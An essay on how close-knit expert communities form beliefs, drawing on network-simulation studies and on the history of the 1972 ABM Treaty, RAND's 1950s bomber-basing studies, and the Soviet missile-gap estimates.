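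Fields that advise governments on catastrophes often face difficult problems. Few people are experts on nuclear war or severe reactor accidents, and these experts rarely get direct evidence. These conditions resemble the hard cases in the model, although Rosenstock and colleagues say that nobody has a good sense of which real communities the model represents.

The model also leaves out a more worrying kind of error. In the model, every batch of results is an unbiased sample, so the group goes wrong only through bad luck, and further testing would always correct the mistake. Real experts may share a blind spot, an error or omission that their own checks do not catch. If they all rely on the same faulty instrument or assumption, more data from them will not help, however closely connected they are.

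### What close ties are good for

Zollman thought a closely connected group was better when time is short or when its first estimates are probably close to the truth, and a less connected one was better when accuracy matters above all.

Trust also saves time. People who have worked together for years know whose measurements to rely on, so they can skip much of the checking strangers would need. In the simulations in *Ignorance in Social Networks* (2023), communities whose members discount evidence from their neighbours take longer to reach the truth.

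Close ties also help a group correct mistakes. If one option is clearly better, almost any group finds it, and a group in which everyone is connected to everyone else finds it first. Someone who has misread a gauge or made a calculation error will hear about it sooner from twenty colleagues than from two. Close ties help against bad faith too. Rosenstock and colleagues describe simulations by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner in which some participants only try to win the others over to their own view, and well-connected groups resisted them more successfully. A well-connected group also does better if its members occasionally try the option they believe is worse, because everyone benefits from each experiment.

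### Copying conclusions

The simulated researchers exchange results, but people often learn only what their colleagues think. In *An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning* (2019), volunteers in groups of 40 made guesses one after another and could see some of the earlier guesses. There were 130 sparse groups and 130 dense ones. Late guessers in the dense groups saw more guesses than those in the sparse groups but were less accurate. The proposed explanation is that people give too much weight to the guesses they see, treating each as separate evidence when many are partly copies of earlier ones. In a dense network, the same few early guesses reach a late guesser by many routes and look like broad agreement.

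This supports the worry about density more directly than a simulation can, although the task was artificial. The harm was limited to later participants, and accuracy averaged over all 40 people did not differ significantly between the two kinds of group. If something similar happens in real fields, new recruits would be most at risk, since they meet a consensus and cannot easily tell how many independent observations support it.

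However, Zollman (2010) found in a mathematical analysis that going along with the majority makes groups more reliable in some contexts. Where it does harm, some ways of reducing it do not help.

### Outsiders who stay away

The strongest evidence from real science is about who enters a field. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines what happened after 452 eminent life scientists died early, between 1975 and 2003, while still active in research. Their median age at death was 61. The title alludes to Max Planck's remark that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die.

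The three economists took each paper that a star had produced as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life and used an algorithm to find other papers on the same topic. The algorithm used subject keywords, titles and abstracts. It ignored citations and co-authorship, so it did not define a field by who knew whom. This gave 3,076 small subfields that had lost a star. The economists compared them with 31,142 similar subfields whose stars were alive, matching them on the journal and year of the original paper, its citations and number of authors, and the star's age. The two sets had followed the same course before the deaths, so it is reasonable to attribute the later differences to the deaths.

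After a star scientist died, publications by the star's former co-authors fell by 20.7%, while publications by everyone else rose by 8.6% and fully made up for the fall within about five years. Most of the new authors had done little or no work in the subfield while the star was alive, so they were not old rivals. They worked on the subfield's main questions but drew on ideas from outside it, and most of the growth came from papers that did not cite the star's work. Among papers by people who had never written with the star, those that later ranked in the top 1% for citations increased most, by about 38%, while the number of little-cited papers hardly changed.

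Open obstruction does not seem to explain why outsiders had stayed away. Only three of the 452 stars had recently sat on grant review panels at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, and only three had edited journals. The economists think that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a leading figure. The increase was about 13% in the subfields of the more highly cited stars. In the other subfields it was about 4%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

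Azoulay and colleagues then looked only at the subfields of the more highly cited stars, to see whether the people left behind could also keep outsiders away. They divided the subfields at the median on several measures and estimated the change in papers by people who had never written with the star:

| Measure | Change in subfields below the median | Change in subfields above the median |
|---|---|---|
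| Clustering in the co-authorship network | +13.8% | +6.6% |
| Star's co-authors who sat on NIH grant panels | +14.3% | −7.5% |
| Editorials written by the star's co-authors | +15.8% | +9.0% |
| Share of NIH money in the subfield that went to co-authors | +19.0% | +8.8% |

The differences are all in the same direction, but several, including the difference in clustering, are too small to rule out chance. They are correlations, since nobody assigned fields to be tight-knit. The evidence for the main result is much stronger than the evidence that close ties protect a field from newcomers.

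Even the main result does not show that the subfields were wrong, because citations measure attention and the new papers mostly did not overturn earlier findings. The newcomers also did less work elsewhere, so total scientific output did not rise. Azoulay and colleagues decline to draw policy conclusions, partly because a young field may benefit from leaders who keep it to shared assumptions and methods. They also warn that their findings may not apply outside the life sciences. Still, the findings suggest that a field can stay insular without anyone turning outsiders away, if a leading figure's presence discourages outsiders from trying to enter.

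### Outside members and rival theories

A group's insularity is a separate problem from how much its members communicate. *Free Information Disrupts Even Bayesian Crowds* (2026) simulates groups that vary in how much people communicate and how strongly they prefer to talk to others like themselves, a tendency called homophily. Beliefs settled on the truth only when communication was high and homophily was low. Homophily did the most harm to people whose first impressions were wrong. A group can therefore communicate a great deal without danger if its members talk to people who see things differently. The remedy for a close-knit field would be to add outside contacts without reducing internal discussion.

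*Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) uses another simulation to examine what people have to tell each other for this to work. It recreates an eighteenth-century dispute about burning. Supporters of phlogiston believed that things give off a substance when they burn and so become lighter, while under the oxygen theory they take up gas and become heavier. In one experiment, eight simulated observers measure gas uptake, which both theories initially predict equally well. Eight others measure weight, which distinguishes between the theories, and find that it increases.

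Both groups consider both theories, as Paul Feyerabend, a philosopher who wanted scientists to keep rival theories alive, would have advised. When they share only what each theory predicts, the gas observers come to favour phlogiston and the weight observers oxygen, and they keep disagreeing despite being in contact. When they also share how strongly they favour each theory, the gas observers switch to oxygen. In a further experiment, four well-informed observers shared their evidence with twenty who had only weak data. Again, learning which theory others favoured spread the change of mind, while sharing predictions mainly made forecasts more accurate.

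So it may not be enough for a field to invite outsiders to its meetings and compare figures with them. Members also need to hear that the outsiders think another theory is better, and take this seriously. But the result depends on how the simulation is set up. The designers supplied both theories, one of them fitted the final evidence, and the better-placed observers happened to be right. If the confident group were wrong, the same exchange could spread its error, much as in the experiment with guesses. People in real disputes may also have to come up with the better theory first.

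### What to look for in a historical case

A historian can check whether rival ideas survived long enough for someone to test them. Budgets, appointments and publications show whether anyone still had a job or grant to work on an option that most colleagues had rejected. When the disagreement ended is informative only alongside the evidence available by then, since a competent group should agree quickly on an easy question. Quick agreement on a hard question with little data is a warning sign.

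It also matters whether outsiders could test the group's claims. They would need the data, the technical means to repeat a calculation, and a way to reach the officials the group advised. Even if a field rejected no challengers, it may not have been open, because potential challengers may have been too discouraged to try, as Azoulay and colleagues suspect happened in the life sciences. Better evidence of openness would be newcomers from other disciplines who changed the group's beliefs, or a critic whose objection led to a published correction.

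Fields also differ in how soon and how clearly events contradict a mistaken belief. An operator who misunderstands a pump may find out the same day, but a strategist with a mistaken theory of nuclear war may never find out. Where clear results are rare, members can agree on an answer long before they have much evidence for it.

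## How did a small circle of strategists shape the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty?

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to leave almost all of their people undefended against each other's nuclear missiles. Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, each could build only two small sites of interceptors, the missiles that shoot down incoming warheads, and neither could defend its whole territory. Emanuel Adler (1992) argues in *The emergence of cooperation* that an American epistemic community worked out the reasoning behind this agreement, won over its own government and then helped to win over Moscow. No two countries had fought each other with nuclear weapons, so leaders had to rely largely on experts' theories and models to judge how such a war might start. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum that links to Adler's paper compares the arms controllers to the effective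 altruism movement.

### Why a defence can make war more likely

Suppose countries A and B each have 1,000 single-warhead missiles, and an attack with all 1,000 would destroy 900 of the other side's missiles before they could take off. The victim could still fire its last 100 at the attacker's cities. Now suppose A has 100 interceptors, each of which stops one warhead. The table shows how many warheads would land on A.

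| | A has no defence | A has 100 interceptors |
|---|---|---|
| B attacks first with everything | 1,000 | 900 |
| A attacks first and B fires what it has left | 100 | 0 |

Without interceptors, A would suffer less by attacking first, but 100 warheads hitting its cities would still make the attack senseless. With interceptors, A could attack first and escape unharmed. They would hardly help if B attacked first, so B's leaders may suspect that A built them for an attack, even if A only wanted protection. In a crisis, B would have a reason to fire early, while it still had 1,000 missiles, and A's leaders, knowing this, would have a reason to fire even earlier.

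In calmer times B would build more missiles. If A always keeps enough weapons to destroy nine-tenths of B's force, B needs 1,000 missiles to be sure of landing 100 warheads when A has no interceptors. If A has 100 interceptors, B needs 2,000 missiles, because 200 would survive the attack and the interceptors would stop half of them. The interceptors therefore lead B to build 1,000 extra missiles, and A to build more weapons to keep up. Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense under Kennedy and Johnson, called this the "action-reaction phenomenon".

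Real forces were less vulnerable than those in this example. Missiles of the 1960s were not accurate enough to destroy nine silos in ten, and both countries came to keep many missiles in submarines, which an attacker could not reliably find. The argument also does not apply to interceptors around B's silos, which would save some of B's missiles from a first strike and so make retaliation more certain. The treaty reflects this distinction, because it let each country defend a field of missile silos at one of its two sites and its capital at the other.

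Most senior American officers thought the theory odd. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, whom Adler quotes, explained that it seemed to imply the United States should perhaps not aim at Soviet missiles, and perhaps should not defend its own cities even if it could.

### From seminars to government posts

Adler describes the spread of the idea as a kind of evolution. Experts produce new ideas, a government selects some as a basis for policy, and these then spread abroad and become established.

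Some of the experts came from the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California that worked mainly for the US Air Force. There, the mathematician Albert Wohlstetter had made the vulnerability of American bombers and missiles a central concern. Others were physicists and engineers around the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who had often worked together in wartime laboratories. At Harvard, the economist Thomas Schelling used game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide, to analyse threats and bargaining between enemies.

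Some of these people had favoured defences at first. In the early 1950s MIT recruited at least twenty physicists for Project Charles, which concluded that the country could defend itself against Soviet bombers and should start doing so promptly. Jerome Wiesner, an MIT engineer, later directed the staff of the Gaither study, a review of American defences for President Eisenhower in 1957. Wiesner wrote that its conclusions convinced him that no defence effort could prevent an enormous loss of life in a major nuclear war. His account, though written after the event, is evidence that technical findings changed at least one leading member's mind.

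The ideas came together in 1960. In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, published in the journal *Daedalus*, Schelling (1960) wrote that the revolution in thinking about arms control was "barely started". The issue became a book, and its first printing of 20,000 copies sold out. In 1961 Schelling and Morton Halperin, a young political scientist at Harvard, published *Strategy and Arms Control*. They defined arms control as military cooperation between potential enemies to make war less likely, make it less destructive if it came, and reduce the cost of preparing for it. Schelling and Halperin thought that some weapons could make both sides safer, provided that neither side could destroy them in a surprise attack, whereas advocates of disarmament saw weapons themselves as the danger. They also thought that enemies could cooperate through informal understandings.

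When Kennedy became president in 1961, members and allies of this circle took jobs that gave them a say over nuclear policy.

| Person | Came from | Post |
|---|---|---|
| Jerome Wiesner | MIT | Kennedy's science adviser |
| McGeorge Bundy | Harvard | National security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson |
| Carl Kaysen | Harvard | Bundy's deputy |
| Alain Enthoven | RAND | Head of systems analysis at the Pentagon |
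| Jack Ruina | University of Illinois, later MIT | Head of the Pentagon agency that ran research on missile defence |
| John McNaughton | Harvard Law School | Assistant Secretary of Defense |
| Morton Halperin | Harvard | Pentagon official under Johnson, then on Nixon's National Security Council staff |

Personal ties mattered in at least one of these appointments. According to Fred Kaplan's history *The Wizards of Armageddon*, Schelling turned down a Pentagon post on arms control and recommended his friend McNaughton. When McNaughton protested that he knew nothing about the subject, Schelling offered to teach him, so an advocate of the idea entered the Pentagon without public debate about it.

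Even so, the community lost its first big decision. In 1964 Wiesner and Herbert York, a former head of Pentagon research, argued in an article that more weapons would not bring more security. Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, called it "dirty pool". That year the Soviet Union paraded what looked like an interceptor, and the American military pressed for a system to match. In January 1967 McNamara brought past and present science advisers and research chiefs to the White House, and none recommended a defence against a Soviet attack. But Johnson faced strong pressure from Congress and an election the next year, and in September 1967 McNamara announced Sentinel, a light system to guard against China.

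### How much did they have to agree on?

Adler called the community an aggregation of factions that shared common ground against various rivals. One group of scientists wanted disarmament and accepted arms control as a temporary measure, while the economists generally treated it as part of military strategy. The community was opposed by strategists who thought a country could fight and win a nuclear war, as William Borden had suggested in 1946. It was also opposed by the peace movement, which wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, though the Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, one of the movement's main organisations, sometimes helped the arms controllers.

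The factions only partly met Haas's four requirements. They shared a causal belief, that forces vulnerable to a first strike invite one, and a short-term aim, to limit such forces by negotiating with Moscow. They did not agree on where the policy should eventually lead. Adler's case therefore suggests that experts can influence policy without sharing a long-term goal, as long as they give officials the same advice on the next decision.

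By 1969 the strategists no longer agreed about missile defence. Donald Brennan had edited the book version of the *Daedalus* issue on arms control, yet he published an article in favour of missile defence that year. Wohlstetter defended Nixon's version of the ABM system before Congress. Both men could cite the goal of preventing war. The scientists were much less divided than the strategists. Herman Kahn, a former RAND strategist, complained that about 90% of the scientists who normally spoke in public opposed the ABM.

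These disagreements are a problem for Adler's argument. If Brennan and Wohlstetter belonged to the community, it was on both sides of the ABM debate and cannot take credit for one side's success. If they stopped belonging once they disagreed, the community agreed by definition, and its agreement explains nothing. A historian could avoid this problem by fixing the list of members in about 1961 and following what each person later advised.

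### How the idea reached Moscow

The main route was the Pugwash conferences, named after the Nova Scotia village where the first one took place in 1957. Scientists from both sides of the Cold War attended as private individuals, so they could explore ideas without committing their governments. Wiesner went to the Moscow meeting in late 1960, weeks before he joined Kennedy's staff. In January 1964, in Udaipur, India, Ruina and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper on missile defence and the arms race.

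The Soviet side was slow to accept the argument. Later that year Major General Nikolai Talensky, who had taken part in Pugwash meetings, published an article that praised missile defences as a source of security. In June 1967 Johnson and McNamara put the American case to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey. Kosygin rejected it because he thought a defensive weapon could hardly be to blame for an arms race.

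Meanwhile the contacts became more regular. From 1965 the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty led a smaller Soviet-American study group on disarmament, which met for ten years. Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, took part before he became Nixon's national security adviser. Adler argues that meetings like these helped teach the Soviets the American way of thinking. As evidence that they accepted it, he cites a November 1971 article by the Soviet strategist V. V. Larionov, whose point the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, later repeated.

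In July 1967 Andrei Sakharov, a designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, urged the party leadership in a letter to accept an American proposal that both countries hold back from building missile defences. His secret work had kept him away from foreigners, and in his memoirs he traced his view to calculations that he and his colleagues had made about how an attacker could overwhelm a defence. A physicist who knew those calculations could reach much the same conclusion without Pugwash. This weakens Adler's account of how the idea spread, but it also suggests that the argument had merit beyond its popularity among Americans.

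### Other explanations

The United States and the Soviet Union began arms control talks in November 1969 and agreed on the framework of a deal in May 1971. Several other forces were pushing them towards an agreement.

| Possible main cause | What the records should show |
|---|---|
| The experts' idea | Soviet leaders using the stability argument in private, and giving up defences that they believed would work |
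| Cost | Both governments cancelling defences to save money, and caring little what the other built |
| Equal forces | Soviet interest in talks rising as its missile numbers caught up, whatever the scientists said |
| Public protest | The White House giving ground after demonstrations and close votes |
| Soviet self-interest | Moscow trying to stop a better American system while keeping its own |

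Cost had some influence. Missile defence was expensive and unreliable, and in 1976 the United States shut down the only site it had completed, months after it opened. But cost alone does not explain why a government would bargain to prevent the other side's defence, since it could let an enemy waste money on a useless one. A government that bargains this way must believe that the defence would make its own missiles less effective, or would force it to pay for more missiles in response. Both beliefs are part of the stability argument.

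Protest mainly affected the treaty's timing. When the Army announced sites near Boston, Chicago and Seattle, residents objected to having nuclear-armed interceptors near their homes. In March 1969 Nixon renamed the system Safeguard and moved most of it away from cities to protect missile silos, and that August the Senate approved its funding by a single vote. Knopf (2018), in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, found that protest movements in general could put arms control on the agenda and help a president get a treaty ratified, but had little influence on its details. If that holds here, the protests help to explain why Nixon wanted an agreement but not why it restricted defences. The protests also depended partly on experts, as physicists from the Argonne National Laboratory helped to lead those near Chicago.

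*What History Can Teach* (Cameron 2020) gives more weight to politics between the two governments. The Soviet Union was rapidly catching up in missiles, while the Vietnam War had turned Congress against new weapons. Nixon wanted the ABM chiefly to trade for a halt to the Soviet build-up. By late 1970 he had little to show from Vietnam or his approaches to China, and he needed a success. After the summit he told Congress that the agreements reduced fear by reducing its causes, which sounded like Schelling. In private he doubted the deal and credited American strength with holding back communism. Paul Nitze, who had scorned Wiesner and York, sat on the delegation that negotiated the treaty. Adler's claim that the American government selected the experts' idea fits McNamara far better than Nixon.

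Learning is hardest to separate from other motives in the Soviet case. Adler himself lists, in a note, other reasons for Moscow to sign. Its leaders feared the American lead in technology, wanted recognition as equals and better relations with the West, and hoped to save money. Limits on both sides benefited the country with the weaker technology, whether or not its leaders thought that defences caused wars. The Soviet Union also had a partly built ABM system, which the treaty allowed it to keep.

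Matthew Evangelista's book *Unarmed Forces* (1999), which Knopf calls the definitive account of such contacts, argues that scientists' transnational links influenced Soviet policy, but that their influence depended on how the state worked. The centralised government gave outsiders few ways to influence policy, but when its leaders took up an idea, they could carry it out with little opposition. On this view, the scientists needed a leader who was already willing to listen.

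We can't answer the question from the dates, because historians disagree about whether Soviet military doctrine began to change in 1964 or at the end of 1966. Soviet officials also openly accepted limits on defences only after Congress had funded an American system. Minutes of Soviet leadership meetings from 1967 to 1971 would be better evidence, especially if they show somebody arguing that the Soviet Union's own defences were dangerous, since an official who wanted only to stop the Americans would have no reason to say that.

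Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, suggests why the treaty could succeed without anyone winning this argument. Its supporters sought disarmament, stability and American advantage, and the treaty served all three purposes. The strategists' influence is clearest in the form of the agreement. Protest, parity and Nixon's need for a success all favoured some deal, but none explains why the limits on defences were permanent while those on offensive missiles lasted only five years.

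### What the treaty left out

The five-year agreement froze land-based missile launchers at about 1,050 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union, with separate ceilings for submarines. It did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry. The United States was already fitting missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile attack several targets. Cameron reports that the Nixon administration expected to have around 3,200 MIRVs when the agreement expired.

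By the strategists' own logic, this was a serious gap. In the earlier example, A used all 1,000 of its missiles to destroy 900 of B's and had none left. With three warheads on each missile, A needs only 334 missiles for the same attack and keeps 666 in reserve. Striking first becomes tempting again, even without interceptors.

Kissinger later defended the decision to go ahead with MIRVs in Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control*. They were the one new offensive programme that already had funding while Soviet forces grew. Officials doubted that Soviet missiles would soon be accurate enough to threaten American ones, and Moscow had ignored hints about discussing a ban. Soviet missiles became accurate sooner than those officials expected, and within a decade the vulnerability of American silos was a leading argument against arms control.

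In the winter of 1985–86 Schelling published "What Went Wrong with Arms Control?" in *Foreign Affairs*. Arms Control Wonk (2013), a blog on nuclear policy, recommends rereading it because Schelling was a founder of the field he was criticizing. He complained that arms control had gone "off the tracks" since 1972, with negotiators arguing over numbers of weapons and neglecting features that could make a first strike possible, such as accuracy, speed and warheads per target. He still believed the theory and blamed the negotiators for abandoning it, so his article does not meet Haas's test, which is whether experts withdraw when their causal beliefs fail. Cameron replies that stability was never the governments' only aim. American leaders kept improving their weapons partly to convince West Germany and other allies that the United States would still defend them, which gave those allies less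 reason to build their own bombs.

### The end of the treaty

President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, and the United States left the treaty in June 2002. He wanted defences against terrorists and countries such as North Korea. The day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia abandoned START II, an agreement that would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles but had never come into force.

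Supporters and critics of the stability argument can each find evidence in what happened next. In May 2002 and again in 2010, with New START, Russia and the United States signed agreements to cut their deployed warheads, so no rapid arms race followed. In 2018, however, Vladimir Putin presented several new nuclear weapons and called them a response to the American withdrawal, though he may have wanted them anyway. The American defence was also a weak test of the theory, because the 44 long-range interceptors it had by then were far too few to stop even a reduced Russian retaliation.

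Little remains of the arms control structure that grew up after 1972. The treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles ended in 2019. Russia suspended its part in New START in 2023. That treaty had already been extended once, the most its terms allowed, and it expired on 5 February 2026, ending its limit of 1,550 deployed warheads on each side. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the partial test ban of 1963 are still in force, but neither caps the American or Russian arsenal. In January 2025 President Trump ordered work on a missile shield, which he later named Golden Dome, to defend against all adversaries, including Russia and China. If it ever became able to stop hundreds of warheads, Russia's and China's responses would test the stability argument far more severely than their responses to the 44 interceptors have.

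## What did RAND-era nuclear strategists see, and what did they miss?

The case for the 1972 treaty began with the fear that one country could destroy another's nuclear weapons before they left the ground. In the early 1950s a few civilians at RAND showed that the bases the Air Force had chosen left most American bombers open to such an attack. But American experts later forecast many times more Soviet long-range missiles than existed, and for decades war planners left fire out of their estimates of nuclear damage.

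### One customer and many secrets

RAND began in 1946 as an Air Force project at the Douglas Aircraft Company. It became an independent nonprofit two years later, but the Air Force still paid for most of its research in the 1950s. A fiftieth-anniversary volume from RAND calls the arrangement a "partnership of trust".

RAND's strategists came from several disciplines and shared a method, systems analysis, which meant comparing whole ways of doing a job, including all their costs and the enemy's likely response, instead of choosing the best aircraft and the cheapest base separately. Game theory also encouraged them to ask what an intelligent opponent would do next.

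Wohlstetter and Rowen (1959), in *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, thanked 33 RAND colleagues for criticism and advice, among them Thomas Schelling, the economists Charles Hitch and Alain Enthoven, and the strategist William Kaufmann. Two years later Hitch was Robert McNamara's comptroller at the Pentagon, and Enthoven worked under Hitch. Rowen also had a Pentagon post, and Kaufmann advised McNamara on nuclear strategy. The acknowledgments show that the paper got plenty of criticism before it went out, but because they name only RAND staff, they don't show how much came from anyone else.

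Secrecy limited who could have criticised the strategists' advice. RAND restricted its main 1956 report on bomber vulnerability to authorised readers and forbade them to quote it. It kept some other papers internal. *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* (Wohlstetter and Hoffman, February 1954) warned that the defences RAND was recommending for the 1950s would be "entirely ineffective" against intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). Wohlstetter and Hoffman marked the paper for RAND's use only and told colleagues not to cite it outside. The paper is good evidence that the strategists questioned their own advice, but an outsider could not have known that they did.

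### Bombers on the ground

In the summer of 1951 the Air Staff, the Air Force's headquarters planners, asked RAND about choosing overseas bases. Albert Wohlstetter studied the question with the economists Fred Hoffman and Henry Rowen and an engineer, R. J. Lutz. They briefed the Air Force in 1953 and set out their full analysis in 1954.

The force they studied had about 1,600 B-47 medium bombers, including a reconnaissance version. In peacetime most of the force would sit on 30 bases in the United States. When war began, the medium bombers would move to about 70 bases overseas, because a B-47 could reach targets only about 1,750 nautical miles away and return without refuelling. Soviet industrial targets were between 3,300 and more than 6,000 nautical miles from the American bases.

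In *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (1954), Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues considered together how far each base was from its targets, the best points for entering Soviet airspace, its supplies, and the places from which Soviet aircraft could attack it. A base close to its targets saves fuel but is also close to the enemy. The team then estimated the cost of four ways of running the force.

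| Arrangement | What it offered | What was wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers operate from bases near the Soviet Union | Short flights | Easy for Soviet aircraft to reach, with too little warning to fly the bombers away |
| Bombers operate from overseas bases farther back | Somewhat less exposure | Still far more vulnerable than American bases |
| Bombers fly from the United States and refuel from tanker aircraft | Distance from Soviet bases | Very expensive |
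| Bombers fly from the United States and land briefly overseas to refuel | Low cost, with few bombers on exposed bases at any time | Needs access to overseas bases and stocks of fuel |

Cost decided between refuelling in the air and refuelling on the ground. Using tankers to extend the B-47's range to 3,600 nautical miles cost three times as much as operating at its normal range. Extending it to 4,200 miles cost five times as much, and to 5,200 miles ten times. Building and supporting a refuelling base added only about 15% to the three-year cost of a bomber wing. In a summer campaign to destroy 80% of a set of Soviet industrial targets, the tanker system cost 3.2 times as much as refuelling on the ground.

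The team's vulnerability estimates alarmed people. A single mass raid using 120 atomic bombs, four for each American base, would destroy an estimated 75% to 85% of the medium bombers if they had too little warning. With adequate warning, crews could fly the aircraft away, and losses would fall below 20%. Many American bases lay too near the edge of the planned radar network to count on that warning. The planned overseas bases were even more vulnerable. Five-sixths of them were within 100 miles of the sea, and a few bombs could destroy most of the aircraft that had survived the attack on the United States.

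The team recommended the fourth arrangement. An overseas base that stores fuel and is used by bombers only for short stops is a much poorer target than one with rows of parked bombers. The team also wanted better radar and a faster evacuation order, triggered automatically by unidentified aircraft.

### Why had the Air Force not seen it?

Air Force planners valued overseas bases because bombers could attack more often from them. In an earlier RAND paper, *Campaign Time Pattern, Sortie Rate, and Base Location*, Wohlstetter and Rowen (1952) considered that bombers based overseas might fly over 2.5 times as many missions in the same period as an equal number based at home. That is an advantage if the bombers survive, but the planners were comparing forces as they would stand before an attack.

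RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956) reported that even war games at the highest level had ended reassuringly, with the United States devastated but still able to strike back. But the organisers had usually fixed the amount of warning in advance. They had also often sent the imaginary Soviet bombers straight into the strongest American defences to exercise those defences, although a player free to choose would have flown around them.

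RAND's team tried to plan a Soviet attack as a sensible Soviet commander would. One plan for 1956 used 148 bombers, about a fifth of the estimated Soviet force. Two-thirds of them were Bulls, an old copy of the American B-29. The bombers would fly at night at around 1,000 feet, through gaps in the radar, to 35 targets in the United States. After allowing for breakdowns, navigation errors and losses to American fighters, the team estimated that 102 bombs would go off over their targets and 95% of the American aircraft would be lost. In another version, with four hours' warning, most of the aircraft would get away, but at most 12% would be ready to fight, and a second wave could hit the airfields where the rest had to land.

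RAND proposed some fifty measures and put their cost at about 5% of planned spending on the bomber force and its defence. The study was about "how best to spend whatever budget is chosen" and left open whether the Air Force needed more bombers or fewer. Leaving that question open is perhaps the clearest sign of the sponsor's influence. RAND was willing to tell the Air Force that its plans were dangerous, which a captured adviser would have avoided, but it did not question the size of the force.

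Some Air Force officers also saw the danger that RAND's civilian analysts identified. By February 1953 the Air Force's Air Defense Command had its own top-secret study of the cost and effectiveness of defending the country, which RAND later cited as one of several studies pointing to the same danger. In 1954 Wohlstetter and colleagues acknowledged that the official programme was already moving towards the system they preferred. RAND's close ties to the Air Force, its sponsor, also helped the analysts. Officers on the Air Staff and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, gave them information, and RAND briefed its findings widely within the Air Force.

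The work had some checks too. A second team, under R. L. Belzer, confirmed part of the result. Wohlstetter called its investigation independent, although Belzer was a RAND colleague. An Air Staff committee analysed the study in September 1953. These reviewers could test whether radar would detect a bomber at 1,000 feet, but they couldn't find out whether Soviet leaders intended to try such an attack. The British physicist Patrick Blackett, who helped pioneer the use of science in wartime military planning, publicly raised the question of Soviet intentions in 1961. He argued that the balance between the two countries was much steadier than Wohlstetter claimed.

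### The missiles that were not there

By 1956 RAND was also planning for missiles. American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have an ICBM in series production by 1960 or 1961. RAND examined a hypothetical 1961 attack on the bomber force with 250 ICBMs and found that about 70% of the bombers and tankers would be damaged.

Simple arithmetic gives a result close to RAND's figure. RAND assumed that a little under half of the 250 missiles would work, and that each one that arrived would have about a 40% chance of damaging the aircraft at its target. If 120 arrived at the 55 bases then planned, each base would receive slightly more than two on average. The chance that two missiles both fail to do damage is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, so about two-thirds of the aircraft would be damaged.

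The figure of 250 was an assumption for a test, but RAND believed that its estimates of Soviet strength were reasonable or low. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, on a rocket developed as an ICBM. That December, American intelligence judged that the Soviet missile programme had "an extremely high priority". In 1960 John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the charge that the United States was falling behind, and the supposed shortfall became known as the missile gap. Later findings differed greatly from the forecasts.

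| When | Who | Soviet ICBM launchers |
|---|---|---|
| September 1956 | RAND's test case | 250 missiles fired in 1961 |
| February 1960 | American intelligence agencies jointly | 140–200 in mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | Air Force intelligence, dissenting | About 50 in mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | The agencies jointly | 10–25 |
| Later estimate | The agencies jointly | 4 of the first type, all at one complex |

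The September 1961 estimate is *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The count of four launchers comes from a later estimate, which excludes the test range. The State Department has published both. If all 25 launchers in the higher figure had worked and each had fired at a different base, about ten of RAND's 55 bases would have been damaged. Under the same assumptions, four launchers would have damaged one or two.

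The case for hurrying to protect the force against missiles depended on this number, and so did the argument that the United States was losing the race. RAND's warning about bombers did not, because its hypothetical 1956 attack used aircraft that the Soviet Union already had and caught the Americans with too little warning.

### What caused the missile gap?

Uncertainty explains most of it. The Soviet Union was closed to foreigners, and its leaders boasted about their missiles. A CIA study of the dispute blames an "information gap of major proportions". It says that spies, intercepted communications and photographs closed the gap in late 1961. Until then, analysts could follow test launches much more easily than they could find missiles at bases. A fuller text of the September estimate, *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), counts 39 launches from the Tyuratam test range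 between January and mid-September. A busy test range can mean that a country is about to deploy a missile or that it is developing a better one, as the Soviet Union was. Its first ICBM was powerful and reliable but cumbersome, and in about 1958 Soviet leaders apparently decided to build only a few and wait for the next model.

The Soviet Union did have a large missile force, but most of it was positioned to hit Europe. In 1961 the agencies estimated that it had 250 to 300 medium-range launchers, almost the same number as in their estimate that June, so they were not exaggerating every Soviet weapon.

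Sponsors' interests show more clearly where the intelligence agencies disagreed. Air Force intelligence still gave the highest figure after the others had cut theirs. It forecast about 250 Soviet launchers for mid-1963, while the joint estimate for mid-1964, a year later, was 205 to 235. The Air Force stood to gain from a large Soviet threat because it operated the bombers and most of the long-range missiles meant to counter it. Its officers also reasoned that Moscow would have deployed its first ICBM in substantial numbers, because the missile had come early and performed well. John Gresham, in a popular history for the Warfare History Network, writes that the armed services' opinions often prevailed over the CIA's in the early years, when estimates were little more than guesses.

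Closeness had little to do with it at this stage, since the agencies were rivals and recorded their dissents in footnotes. In February 1960 their joint estimate projected 35 Soviet missiles on launchers by the middle of the year. That month a working group of Army, Navy, Air Force, CIA and other intelligence staff began to examine where the missiles were deployed, and in April it reported that the test range was the only operational site. The agencies then re-examined all their evidence for a new estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965*, but they did not sharply cut their projections until September 1961.

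Secrecy prolonged the error in public. Voters in 1960 could not see the evidence on either side, and most of RAND's readers could not check the Soviet numbers in its reports. The government has blacked out many of the lines that describe the new evidence, even in the published version of the September 1961 estimate.

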